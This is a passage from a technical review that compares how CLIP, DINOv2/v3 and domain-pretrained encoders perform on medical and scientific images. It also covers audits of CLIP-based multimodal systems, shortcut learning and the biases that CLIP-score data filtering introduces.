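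The classifiers were trained on 122,167 labelled cells from four public collections and tested on 260 cells from a fifth, half of them leukaemic. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "neighbour vote" combines the linear probe with the labels of the 20 most similar training cells. LoRA makes small changes to the encoder's weights.

| Encoder | Patches per image | Linear probe | Probe with neighbour vote | LoRA |
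|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom | 256 | 89.2 | 94.2 | 93.1 |
| BiomedCLIP | 196 | 69.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| CLIP | 49 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 91.2 |

With frozen encoders, DinoBloom classified 67 more of the 260 cells correctly than CLIP did. BiomedCLIP, which was pretrained on general biomedical data, classified only 16 more correctly than CLIP, a difference that could easily be chance in a test this small.

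The neighbour vote is informative because it depends directly on which cells each encoder places close together. It raised DinoBloom's score by 5 points and lowered CLIP's by nearly 8. Zamora and colleagues think that weaker encoders group cells by staining, lighting or scanner, so the neighbours of a leukaemic cell are often healthy cells from a laboratory with similar equipment. Tip-Adapter's votes would have the same weakness.

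After three passes through the training data using LoRA, with fewer than half a million trainable weights, CLIP's score rose by 27.7 points. It classified five more cells correctly than frozen DinoBloom and 30 more than BiomedCLIP, which was also trained with LoRA. Zamora and colleagues conclude that light adaptation can make up for most of the advantage of specialised pretraining. That seems right for anyone with 122,000 labelled cells, but the study didn't test LoRA with a few dozen, which is all that many laboratories using CLIP have.

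A second task was to tell two kinds of leukaemia apart. On a random split of the data, a probe on frozen CLIP was 100 per cent accurate. On cells from new collections, it recognised 3 of 130 cells of one kind, and a probe on DinoBloom recognised none. Each kind of leukaemia in the training data had come from a single source, so the image background was probably enough to identify it.

### Photographs of the eye, with different texts

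*Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models* compares different training material for the same starting encoder. Hallitschke and her co-authors trained several copies of the same OpenAI CLIP model (ViT-B/16) on eye images, with a different kind of text for each copy. One copy learned from fixed sentences such as "A fundus image showing mild diabetic retinopathy", another from sentences enriched with synonyms, a third from clinical descriptions and keywords, and a fourth from figures and captions in eye research papers.

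They tested the copies on 110 tasks from six collections and reported AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. BiomedCLIP is included for reference.

| Training text | Image-text pairs | Distinct texts | Zero-shot | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed sentences | 28,100 | 5 | 60.6 | 67.2 | 80.0 |
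| enriched sentences | 406,757 | 212 | 67.1 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| clinical reports | 22,162 | 3,148 | 61.1 | 75.0 | 85.7 |
| eye research papers | 69,373 | 60,818 | 68.6 | 77.0 | 88.6 |
| BiomedCLIP | 15 million | – | 66.6 | 70.3 | 83.3 |

The nearest-neighbour and probe scores rise with the number of distinct texts, even though those tests use no text, because the content of the training captions changed what the image encoder learned. The number of images matters less than one would expect. A copy trained on only 9,427 photographs from the research-paper set, about as many as the clinical-report set has, scored 88.3 on the probe, still well above the copy trained on 406,757 pairs with enriched sentences.

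The different kinds of text were paired with different images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. Journals publish good photographs of unusual cases, while the fixed sentences were paired with ordinary screening images graded for one disease. Captioning the same images in several ways could separate the two effects.

Zero-shot scores alone would have been misleading for some diseases. For hypertensive retinopathy (retinal damage from high blood pressure), the model trained on research papers had a zero-shot AUROC of 46.5, below the 50 expected by chance. Its nearest-neighbour score was 76.4, the best of all the models, and its probe score was 82.1.

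The study shows convincingly that better text gives a better eye encoder, but its main results don't include CLIP without further training, so they give little evidence of how much general CLIP lacked.

### Hubble images

*PAPERCLIP* (2024), by Mishra-Sharma, Song and Thaler, is a similar project in astronomy, with weaker evidence on this question. It fine-tuned CLIP on Hubble Space Telescope images, pairing each with the abstract of the proposal it was taken for, sometimes shortened by a language model. These abstracts describe what the astronomers hoped to learn, so they may contain little about what is visible in the images.

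The fine-tuned model was better than the original CLIP at finding suitable observations for a written query. But this retrieval test uses both encoders, so the improvement could come mostly from the text encoder learning better embeddings for terms like "gravitational lensing". Only a probe on the image embeddings before and after training would show how much the image encoder itself improved.

### Capsule endoscopy, where medical models lost to CLIP

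In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a pill-sized camera that photographs the small bowel. Wahab, Mehmood and Ugail (*CapCLIP*, 2026) tested general, medical and endoscopic encoders on three collections of these images. They classified each image by its five nearest neighbours in the same collection. They reported the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most images of a class and is usually right when it predicts that class. The averages below are in per cent and weight each class by its size. "Two" means normal against abnormal, and "all" means every label in the collection.

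| Collection and labels | OpenAI CLIP | MedCLIP | BiomedCLIP | EndoSSL | Best CapCLIP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KID2, two | 80.6 | 73.1 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 87.8 |
| KID2, all | 73.7 | 63.9 | 71.3 | 75.3 | 83.7 |
| CrohnIPI, two | 90.4 | 87.0 | 91.7 | 92.8 | 96.8 |
| CrohnIPI, all | 83.8 | 79.2 | 84.9 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Galar, two | 95.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| Galar, all | 79.0 | 73.5 | 78.5 | 80.4 | 80.6 |

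General CLIP beat MedCLIP in all six settings and BiomedCLIP in four, though it was about equal to BiomedCLIP overall, with margins of at most 2.4 points. The MedCLIP result is less surprising given that its training images were all radiographs or similar scans. A grey chest radiograph probably looks no more like a pink bowel than an everyday photograph does, and CLIP was trained on far more images.

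EndoSSL, which was trained without text on colonoscopy and keyhole surgery videos, beat CLIP in five of the six settings. Training on images from a related kind of endoscopy helped where training on medical images in general did not.

CapCLIP is OpenAI's CLIP trained further on roughly 24,000 capsule images from two other collections. The images had labels but no captions, so Wahab and colleagues used GPT-4o to write captions from the medical literature, checked them by hand and kept 15 per class. CapCLIP beat plain CLIP by 6 to 10 points on the first two collections and by less than 2 on Galar. The last column somewhat overstates performance, since it takes the best of six versions separately for each row.

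The encoders probably differ only slightly on Galar because its images are video frames, many of them nearly identical. If a frame's five nearest neighbours were taken within a second of it, almost any encoder will find the right label. A better test would leave all images from the same patient out of the neighbour search.

### Three-dimensional scans

CT and MRI scans are three-dimensional, but CLIP-style encoders accept only two-dimensional images. *Raptor* (An, Jeong et al., 2025) cuts each scan into slices along three directions, encodes every slice with frozen DINOv2 and averages the results over the slices. It then reduces the size of the averages by multiplying them by a random matrix. The only part it trains is a logistic regression on these reduced averages.

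The comparison used 3D MedMNIST, a set of six small benchmarks that cover organs, lung nodules, fractures, adrenal glands, blood vessels and synapses (the contacts between nerve cells). DINOv2 reached an average AUROC of 0.907. Replacing it with the image encoder of CLIP, MedSAM or LLaVA-Med lowered the average to about 0.87. MedSAM outlines structures in medical images and LLaVA-Med is a multimodal language model for biomedicine, so two encoders with medical training did no better than CLIP, a general encoder. DINOv2, which is also general but was trained without text, beat all three.

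An and colleagues also tested five models pretrained on medical scans, most of them on 5,000 to 160,000 volumes. These models average between 0.78 and 0.885 on the six benchmarks. An ordinary three-dimensional network trained from scratch on each benchmark averages 0.888, higher than all five and the CLIP version of the slice method. On fractures it also scored well above DINOv2 (0.759 against 0.677). Pretraining of any kind helped less on these benchmarks than the debate over which kind is best implies.

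The slice method also struggles to detect small features, for reasons unrelated to pretraining. In one test, a classifier had to tell whether a handwritten digit was hidden in a scan of a lung nodule. Its AUROC was 0.988 for digits 64 pixels wide, 0.758 at 32 pixels and 0.520, or chance, at 16. Averaging over 256 slices probably obscures small features, so two encoders could differ greatly in how well they capture fine detail and still score the same.

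### Where DINOv3 holds up and where it fails

Meta trained DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on 1.7 billion images without text. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it with its weights frozen on a wide range of medical tasks. The table gives the best AUROC among the DINOv3 sizes they tested.

| Task | DINOv3 | Other encoders |
|---|---|---|
| 14 findings in chest radiographs | 0.787 | BiomedCLIP 0.777 |
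| pneumonia in chest radiographs | 0.871 | BiomedCLIP 0.883 |
| 18 findings in CT scans | 0.798 | CT-CLIP 0.731 |
| tumour in lymph node slides | 0.840 | UNI 0.965, CONCH 0.961, ResNet-50 0.842 |

On radiographs, DINOv3 performed about as well as an encoder trained on 15 million biomedical images and captions. On CT scans it performed much better than CT-CLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on about 50,000 scans, but its lead almost disappeared when Liu and colleagues replaced the linear probe with nearest neighbours (0.737 at best).

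On tissue slides, however, UNI and CONCH, which were trained on pathology images, beat DINOv3 by more than 12 points, and DINOv3 did no better than a much older network pretrained on ImageNet. DINOv3 also failed badly at outlining tumours in PET scans and nerve cells in electron micrographs, where its error rates were about ten times those of established methods.

Liu and colleagues suggest that features learned from natural photographs are too coarse for the fine boundaries in electron micrographs. For PET, they suggest that DINOv3 responds to the shapes of organs, while the tumour appears as a difference in activity. Both explanations are guesses based on feature maps, but they fit the pattern, since a radiograph has outlines and shading like those in a photograph and a PET scan has very little of either.

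DINOv3 does not use text, so these failures can't come from bad captions, and replacing CLIP with a text-free encoder would not by itself avoid them.

### Five causes that the comparisons mix together

A comparison of two encoders reflects every difference between them. Besides the kind of images in their pretraining data, some of the pairs above differed in the following ways.

| Pair | Same for both | Also different |
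|---|---|---|
| CLIP and BioCLIP 2 | architecture, starting weights | ten more days of training on 32 graphics cards |
| CLIP and BioTrove-CLIP | contrastive training with text | size (ViT-L/14 against ViT-B/16) |
| CLIP and DinoBloom | number of parameters, within 2.5 per cent | text supervision, patch size, length of the embedding |
| CLIP and DINOv2 on scans | slices, averaging, classifier | text supervision, amount of pretraining data |

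Most papers are meant to measure the effect of pretraining domain. The evidence for this effect is strongest when the same weights are trained further on the domain, as with BioCLIP 2 and CapCLIP. MedCLIP's results on the small bowel show that "medical" is too broad to count as a domain.

Training on captions favours image features that captions mention, a bias that DINOv2 and DinoBloom don't have. DINOv2 beat CLIP on wildlife camera images and CT scans but did much worse on insects. When Gu and colleagues replaced species names with class numbers, keeping the same images and encoder, results got worse on every benchmark, so text that carries structure can help the image encoder.

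Model size makes BioTrove-CLIP's result hard to interpret. Size matters less for medical images than for photographs, at least in Liu and colleagues' tests. The three sizes of DINOv3 differed by less than 1 point on the 14 radiograph findings, and the middle size was the best on CT.

*Input resolution and patch size.* All three encoders in the leukaemia study received images of 224 by 224 pixels. The CLIP model splits each image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while DinoBloom splits it into 256 patches of 14 by 14. A cell granule 10 pixels across therefore fills about half of a DinoBloom patch but only a tenth of a CLIP patch. Zamora and colleagues say that pretraining is the main difference between the encoders because their parameter counts match, but a CLIP model with smaller patches might have closed some of the gap. Raising the input resolution does not always help, since the scores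 of all three DINOv3 models on the 14 radiograph findings peaked at 512 by 512 pixels and then fell.

CLIP-style encoders expect red, green and blue channels, usually with 256 levels each. Liu and colleagues copied each grey image three times to fill the channels, which loses no information, though it gives the encoder an unusual input. Other conversions do lose information. A 16-bit microscope image has 65,536 levels, so a plain conversion to 256 merges every 256 neighbouring levels into one. If a faint structure is 100 levels brighter than its background, there is roughly a 61 per cent chance that both end up with the same value. Stretching the brightness range the image uses before the conversion preserves more information.

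Converting a fluorescence image with five stains for a three-channel encoder also loses information. The laboratory can drop two stains, add some together, or encode each stain separately as a grey image. Adding two stains gives a spot that is bright in the first and dim in the second the same value as a spot with the reverse pattern. If every encoder in a study receives the same converted image, the loss lowers all their scores and makes the task look harder.

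### From a probe gap to a claim about pretraining

A gap between two probes shows that a linear classifier can predict the label more easily from one embedding than from the other, given that number of labelled images. This is useful to know because many users will train linear classifiers on these embeddings. Concluding that the web data lacked these images takes more steps than people usually admit.

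The weaker embedding might still contain the information that separates the classes. CLIP was 24.3 points behind BioCLIP 2 with one labelled picture per class and 20.0 behind with five, so some of the gap came from having too few labels to find the right direction in the embedding. A gap that persists with thousands of labels per class is much better evidence that the embedding lacks the information. The leukaemia study had plenty of labels, but its classifier was trained on four collections and tested on a fifth, so CLIP's probe may have found a direction that worked only for the training collections.

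LoRA changes the embeddings, so a high score afterwards doesn't show that the original embeddings contained the information needed to classify blood cells. It does show that CLIP's weights were a good starting point for learning about them. If a lack of blood cells in the web data had been a serious handicap, this learning would probably have taken more than three passes through the fine-tuning data.

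An improvement after specialised training does not prove that the original data was the problem. BioCLIP 2 was trained on 214 million more pictures than the weights it started with, and some of its gain might have come from longer training of any kind. The fundus study controls for this better. It trained four identical copies of CLIP for the same number of passes, and their probe scores still ranged from 80.0 to 88.6. The species comparison lacks a copy of the same CLIP weights trained for just as long on another 214 million ordinary web pictures.

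## Audits of systems built on CLIP

Probes test an encoder by itself, but most people use CLIP inside a finished system, where a language model, a classifier or a data filter works on its output. When such a system gives a wrong answer, any of these parts may be responsible. Finding the errors is easier than tracing their cause, and several published audits do not show which part caused the errors they found.

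### Pictures that CLIP embeds alike

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) attributes many mistakes of multimodal language models to their CLIP image encoder. The researchers searched ImageNet and a LAION collection for pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP embeds almost identically. To find them automatically, they compared CLIP's embeddings with those of DINOv2, which is trained without captions. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

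The team then inspected the pairs for what CLIP had missed and wrote 300 questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. In late 2023 GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best model, scored 38.7 per cent. The open model LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, scored 24.7 per cent, and the first LLaVA scored 6.0 per cent. Four volunteers answered 95.7 per cent of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92 per cent of the pairs if their mistakes were random.

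The first LLaVA's score of 6 per cent is far below guessing because a model gets no credit for answering "left" to both pictures when their right answers are opposite. Suppose a model repeats its answer on a share $q$ of the pairs, and on the rest is equally likely to get both answers right or both wrong. It then scores $(1-q)/2$, so 6 per cent corresponds to repeating the answer on 88 per cent of the pairs, which means the first LLaVA hardly reacted to the difference between the pictures.

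The researchers then used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine kinds and tested ten CLIP-style models on them directly. Each model had to match two pictures with two short captions, and random guessing would again score 25 per cent. The table shows results for four of the models on four of the nine kinds.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Orientation (%) | Counting (%) | State (%) | Colour (%) | Average of all nine (%) |
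|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 428 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| SigLIP, SO-14 | 877 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 37.8 |
| DFN, ViT-H/14 | 986 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| EVA02, ViT-bigE/14 | 5,045 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Larger models and more data helped with colour and with the state of an object (such as whether a flag is blowing or hanging), but not much with the other categories. Each category had only 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score by 6.7 points and small differences are not meaningful. The test also uses CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA does not use, so part of the failure on "facing left" may not apply to LLaVA.

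The argument that other models inherit CLIP's weaknesses rests largely on a correlation. Across the nine kinds of question, CLIP's scores correlate at 0.87 with LLaVA-1.5's and at 0.71 with those of InstructBLIP, another open model with a CLIP-style encoder. But they also correlate at 0.79 with the scores of Google's Bard and at 0.72 with Gemini's, and neither model was openly built on CLIP. *Eyes Wide Shut?* suggests that CLIP's limitations affect those models too, though orientation and counting could just as well have been hard for every vision system of the time.

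The team also changed the encoder, which is a better test. Giving LLaVA the patch outputs of both CLIP and DINOv2 raised its score from 5.5 to 16.7 per cent without hurting its ability to follow instructions. In LLaVA-1.5 the same change raised the score from 24.7 to 28.0 per cent, or to 31.3 with larger pictures. These gains are less impressive than they look, partly because DINOv2 had helped to pick the pairs, so the benchmark favours it. Even the best score is also well below the 50 per cent expected from a model that always detected a difference between the two pictures but picked at random which was which.

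The selection rule also uses only the single embedding of each picture, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 patch outputs, which may hold the missing detail. Even the single embeddings are close but not identical, so the argument from missing information does not rule out a correct answer.

### Information that the language model does not use

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They connected each of four frozen encoders to the same language model and tested each system on six visual tasks that need no expert knowledge. They then solved the same tasks directly from the encoder's output. In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second has four candidate points. The direct method picks the candidate whose patch output is most similar to that of the marked point. They also ran the full systems with a blank picture.

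| Task | Random guessing (%) | CLIP read directly (%) | CLIP with language model (%) | Same system, blank picture (%) | DINOv2 read directly (%) | DINOv2 with language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matching parts of similar objects | 25 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 53.6 | 22.5 |
| matching points in one scene | 25 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 | 81.9 | 17.0 |
| which object is closer | 50 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
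| matching parts with the same use | 25 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 41.1 | 15.5 |
| matching art styles | 50 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
| finding the odd object out | 25–33 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 59.8 | 31.5 |

On most tasks the systems did about as well with a blank picture as with the real one. Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. The direct method still worked on the numbers inside the connecting layer and most of the language model, so the visual information had survived that far. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt hardly helped. They then fine-tuned either the encoder, the connecting layer or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of trainable weights each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the biggest gain on most tasks, and they conclude that it is the bottleneck.

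The direct method has an easier task than the full system because the researchers give it the locations of the marked points, while the language model first has to find the letters A to D in the picture. That must account for some of the gap between the two, and the language model did attend more to the marked points after fine-tuning.

I don't think the two studies contradict each other, because they chose their material differently. *Eyes Wide Shut?* started from pictures on which CLIP does badly, while Fu and colleagues started from tasks that large vision encoders were known to do well. A system needs an encoder that registers the difference between images and a language model that uses it, and each study mostly exposed failures in one of the two. In the row on parts with the same use, both the encoder and the language model fail. CLIP alone is barely above guessing there, so improving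 the language model would not help much without a better encoder. Fu and colleagues saw this in InternVL, a widely used open model, which could not do tasks that its encoder failed.

Other studies from the same period agree with Fu and colleagues on simple pictures. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) trained linear probes on the encoders of two small open models. The probes scored at least 99.47 per cent on two tasks, one about a pair of circles and one about counting line crossings, but the full models struggled with both. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied three CLIP-based models and found that the language model can make up for some weaknesses in CLIP's features.

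### A second shortage of data

The evidence that the language-model side is at fault is even stronger for ordinary classification. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5 a picture and a list of class names to choose from. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP as its image encoder, so it should classify images about as well as CLIP does.

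| Accuracy (%) | Flowers | Cars | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.0 | 77.5 | 95.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, choosing from the list | 10.2 | 0.0 | 62.1 |
| linear probe on LLaVA-1.5's last layer | 96.2 | 82.8 | 97.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 after retraining only its connecting layer | 97.6 | 90.4 | 97.5 |

The models in the last two rows were trained on labelled images, so the fair comparison is a linear classifier on CLIP, which scored 98.6, 91.5 and 97.6. The information was still present at the output end of the language model, and retraining the small layer that connects CLIP to the language model was enough to recover it.

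LLaVA-1.5 lacked training on the class names. It was 82.7 per cent accurate on ImageNet classes that occurred more than 10,000 times in its own training data, but only 3.0 per cent accurate on classes that occurred fewer than ten times. CLIP's accuracy did not depend on those counts. Training on captions that contained the class name worked almost as well as training on direct questions about it, reaching 92.0 per cent accuracy on flowers.

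In a specialised domain, a multimodal language model may fail to name two kinds of tumour even if its encoder separates them, unless its later training included pictures of both with their names. A hospital that tests only the finished model could blame the encoder for a gap in the later training, and filling that gap is much cheaper than replacing the encoder.

*Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025) reports that large multimodal models still classify worse than CLIP and SigLIP.

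### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent open models seldom use OpenAI's CLIP unchanged, but their encoders are still closely related to it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder, whose training began with a CLIP-style stage, and Qwen3-VL's encoder was trained further from SigLIP 2. These models still fail simple visual tests, and researchers now usually check whether the encoder is at fault before blaming it.

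*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on judging how steeply a textured surface slants, and the model did badly. But probes on its encoder explained 98.8 per cent of the variance in one measure of slant and distinguished the two directions of curvature 96 per cent of the time. The study attributes the failure to the step from vision to language.

*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could pick the closest object when a misleading cue, such as an object's height in the picture, pointed to the wrong one. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 42.8 per cent of the time and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B 7.4 per cent, both below chance. A model that ignored the picture would score near chance, so the 7.4 per cent score means that LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B uses the picture but relies on the wrong feature.

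Successful probes also need careful interpretation. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of comparisons between pictures, cites evidence that probes can overstate how much these models draw from the picture unless researchers also test with the picture removed. A probe deep inside a language model may be detecting a good guess based on the question.

The titles of two 2026 medical studies describe a similar symptom: *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* and *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. The symptom alone does not show which component is at fault. If an answer stays the same after someone erases a lesion, the encoder may never have captured the lesion, or the language model may not have used that information.

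### Right answers for the wrong reason

A shortcut is harder to notice than an ordinary error because the system scores well until the data change. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts inside encoders in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

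Their method, BiLRP, explains why an encoder gives two pictures similar embeddings. The dot product of two embeddings is a sum over their entries. For each entry, the method works backwards through the network and divides the value among regions of the picture. It then multiplies the shares from the two pictures:

$$\text{BiLRP}=\sum_k \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big)\otimes \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

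Here $\Phi_k$ is entry $k$ of the embedding, and LRP is the procedure that divides its value among parts of the image. Suppose an entry is 0.6 for each of two radiographs, and 0.5 of that comes from a printed letter in each image. The entry adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the similarity, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of this comes from the two letters together.

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to audit PubMedCLIP, which is OpenAI's CLIP trained further on captioned radiology images. They trained a classifier on its frozen embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs, and it reached a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6 per cent. With BiLRP, they found that the similarity between the COVID-positive images they examined came from text printed on them. The classifier was right about every image from one of the two source collections, an older American one. In the other, a mixed collection hosted on GitHub,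 it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of patients without COVID-19.

That is 10 of 25 patients, so the true rate could be from about 23 to 59 per cent. The classifier's training data are also partly responsible. All 272 positive training images came from the GitHub collection, while 2,552 of the 2,720 negative images came from the other collection. Any feature that identified the GitHub collection was therefore good evidence of COVID-19 during training, whichever encoder produced it.

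The same study found a clearer case in general CLIP, using photographs of trucks. CLIP matched photographs of two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the researchers pasted a logo onto every test picture, CLIP's accuracy over eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. Of two encoders trained without captions, one lost 0.3 points and the other lost nothing. The researchers then removed the features in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, and accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0 per cent. Among these audits, this one traces a fault to CLIP's image encoder most completely, because changing the encoder removed the fault. The researchers did not report the same repair for PubMedCLIP.

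They argue that CLIP learns to attend to text because text in a picture helps it match the picture to its caption. If so, the tendency comes more from the training objective than from any particular dataset, and training on more radiographs would not remove it as long as their captions still correlated with the printed marks.

### Chest drains in MedCLIP

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. One older network, trained on a large American collection of chest radiographs, had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without.

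Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for this shortcut in MedCLIP's frozen image encoder by attaching 17 linear probes at successive depths. The final probe scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than the older network's. The predicted probabilities were too confident in every test.

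Pedersen and colleagues also measured confidence at each depth, defined as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Confidence was low until the thirteenth of 16 blocks. It then rose most for patients with a pneumothorax, and among patients without one, it was higher for those with a drain. They interpret this as a shortcut that emerges late. Earlier work with artificial marks had linked late-emerging shortcuts to small local objects. The measure does not distinguish confident positive predictions from confident negative ones, so I find the evidence suggestive at best.

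The labels are a bigger problem. A program had marked which patients without a pneumothorax had a drain, and it marked one in 46 per cent of their test images, which seems high. When the researchers inspected five images closely, they found drains in three that the program had marked as drain-free. They also found an image of a skull labelled with lung diseases in the Spanish collection they used.

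A good encoder for radiographs should register a chest drain, since a radiologist needs to see it. The shortcut arises when a classifier learns to rely on drains because they correlate with its training labels, so the study does not show that the encoder is at fault. It also provides no evidence about what general CLIP lacks, because MedCLIP learned from medical images.

### Radiology models away from home

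Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, trained two CLIP-style models on radiographs and reports from a Spanish hospital. They tested whether the models could match each image in OpenI, a separate American collection, to its exact report. Random guessing would rank the right report in the top ten of 6,800 candidates for about ten images. The models did so for about 14 and 15.

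The models also performed poorly on the in-distribution Spanish data, so distribution shift may not fully explain the poor results. They ranked the correct report in the top ten about 0.25 per cent of the time, roughly four times the rate expected from guessing. Many reports also have identical or nearly identical text, and the test counts an equivalent report as a miss. Bouaziz and colleagues say that their scores do not measure clinical retrieval.

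They also tested two published models, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP, without retraining. The models' average AUROCs on five findings in CheXpert were 0.56 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. CheXzero started from OpenAI's CLIP weights, so its low score could count as evidence against models derived from CLIP. But its developers reported about 0.89 for the same five findings in 2022, and a drop that large suggests a difference in prompts or preparation. In a supplementary test, 13 unrelated networks all averaged between 0.48 and 0.51 on CheXpert, which makes a fault in the test procedure even more likely.

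A third result is easier to trust. Linear probes on the frozen embeddings could partly predict which folder an image came from. The folders may not correspond to hospitals, but if an embedding contains information about an image's origin, any classifier built on it could use that information as a shortcut. Removing the information reduced accuracy on the medical task.

### BiomedCLIP on rare findings

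Sadman, Zulkernine and Kwan (2025), in *Interpreting Biomedical VLMs on High-Imbalance Out-of-Distributions*, tested BiomedCLIP on IU-Xray, another name for the same American collection. The collection was not in BiomedCLIP's training data. A program labelled each case from its report, using a set of 14 labels. About 2,400 cases have no finding, and 20 have a pneumothorax. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, for a few of the labels.

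| Label | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| no finding | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| enlarged heart | 0.216 | 0.421 | 0.490 |
| pleural effusion | 0.080 | 0.343 | 0.387 |
| pneumonia | 0.042 | 0.286 | 0.267 |
| collapsed lung tissue | 0.135 | 0.410 | 0.091 |
| pneumothorax | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.000 |

Sadman and colleagues found that zero-shot BiomedCLIP assigns nearly every label to nearly every image, so it adds little over a baseline that always answers yes. If a share $p$ of cases has a label, that baseline has a precision of $p$, a recall of 1 and an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. For the label "no findings", which applies to 2,400 of the 3,955 reports, the baseline's F1 is 0.76, slightly higher than BiomedCLIP's 0.749. For enlarged hearts, with 415 cases, the baseline's F1 is 0.19 and BiomedCLIP's is 0.216.

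The linear probe used the same frozen image embeddings and did much better on four of these labels, so a good part of the zero-shot failure comes from the text side. The cause of the remaining low scores is harder to determine. The test set was a fifth of the data and had only about four cases of pneumothorax, too few to evaluate any encoder.

The overall ranking is also unreliable. The paper reports an average F1 of 0.105 for zero-shot, 0.183 for the probe and 0.235 for fine-tuning, but averaging its scores for the 14 labels gives 0.14, 0.20 and 0.17, which puts the probe first. Zero-shot BiomedCLIP ranks last in both sets of averages.

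### What a CLIP filter throws away

The systems discussed so far use CLIP's output while they run. Filtering training data with CLIP passes its limits on to other models during training, much as filtering editing pairs does. LAION-2B kept an English image-caption pair from the web only if CLIP gave the image and caption a cosine similarity of at least 0.28.

In an example with invented scores, a filter uses CLIP to score three image-caption pairs. A photo of a dog captioned "our dog at the beach" gets 0.31, a micrograph captioned "cells under the microscope" gets 0.29, and another micrograph captioned "mitochondria in HeLa cells" gets 0.22 because CLIP has learned little about those words or that pattern. The filter drops only the third pair, which has the most useful caption for training, and the filtered set contains no sign that the pair was removed.

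If a filter keeps a share $r$ of all pairs but only a share $r_c$ of those from one domain, that domain's share of the data changes by the factor $r_c/r$. For example, if 30 per cent of all pairs survive but only 10 per cent of micrographs, micrographs become three times rarer than under random selection. For LAION-400M, Udandarao and colleagues found a trend of about 6 points of accuracy per tenfold change in concept frequency, which would imply a loss of roughly 3 points here. That loss is modest on its own, but it falls on concepts that were already scarce.

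*Who's in and who's out?*, by Hong and colleagues, is an audit of CLIP filtering on DataComp's pool of image-text pairs from the web. The filter excluded data about several groups, including LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, at higher rates. Some of these groups were already underrepresented, and filtering made them more so, an effect the researchers call exclusion amplification.

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* reports that about half the images in LAION-2B contain written text, and that around 30 per cent of the words in the captions also appear in the image. CLIP gives such pairs high scores because it reads the text, as Kauffmann and colleagues found with the logos. A medical scan from a web page with the diagnosis printed on it may therefore pass a CLIP-score filter more easily than one without text.

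Neither audit measured how many medical or scientific images a CLIP filter removes, so the argument about those images relies on how the filter works and on the audits' findings about people. Researchers could measure this with DataComp, which published its list of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from before any CLIP filtering. They could identify the radiographs and micrographs with a specialised classifier and count how many pass the filter.

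## How to test whether CLIP represents a domain

The easiest test of whether CLIP suits a domain is to search the web data for images like the laboratory's own, which requires no training or labelling. The next easiest tests estimate how well CLIP will do with text labels alone. Only a comparison on labelled images shows what the image embeddings contain, and it takes several hundred labels.

### Search an open pretraining set

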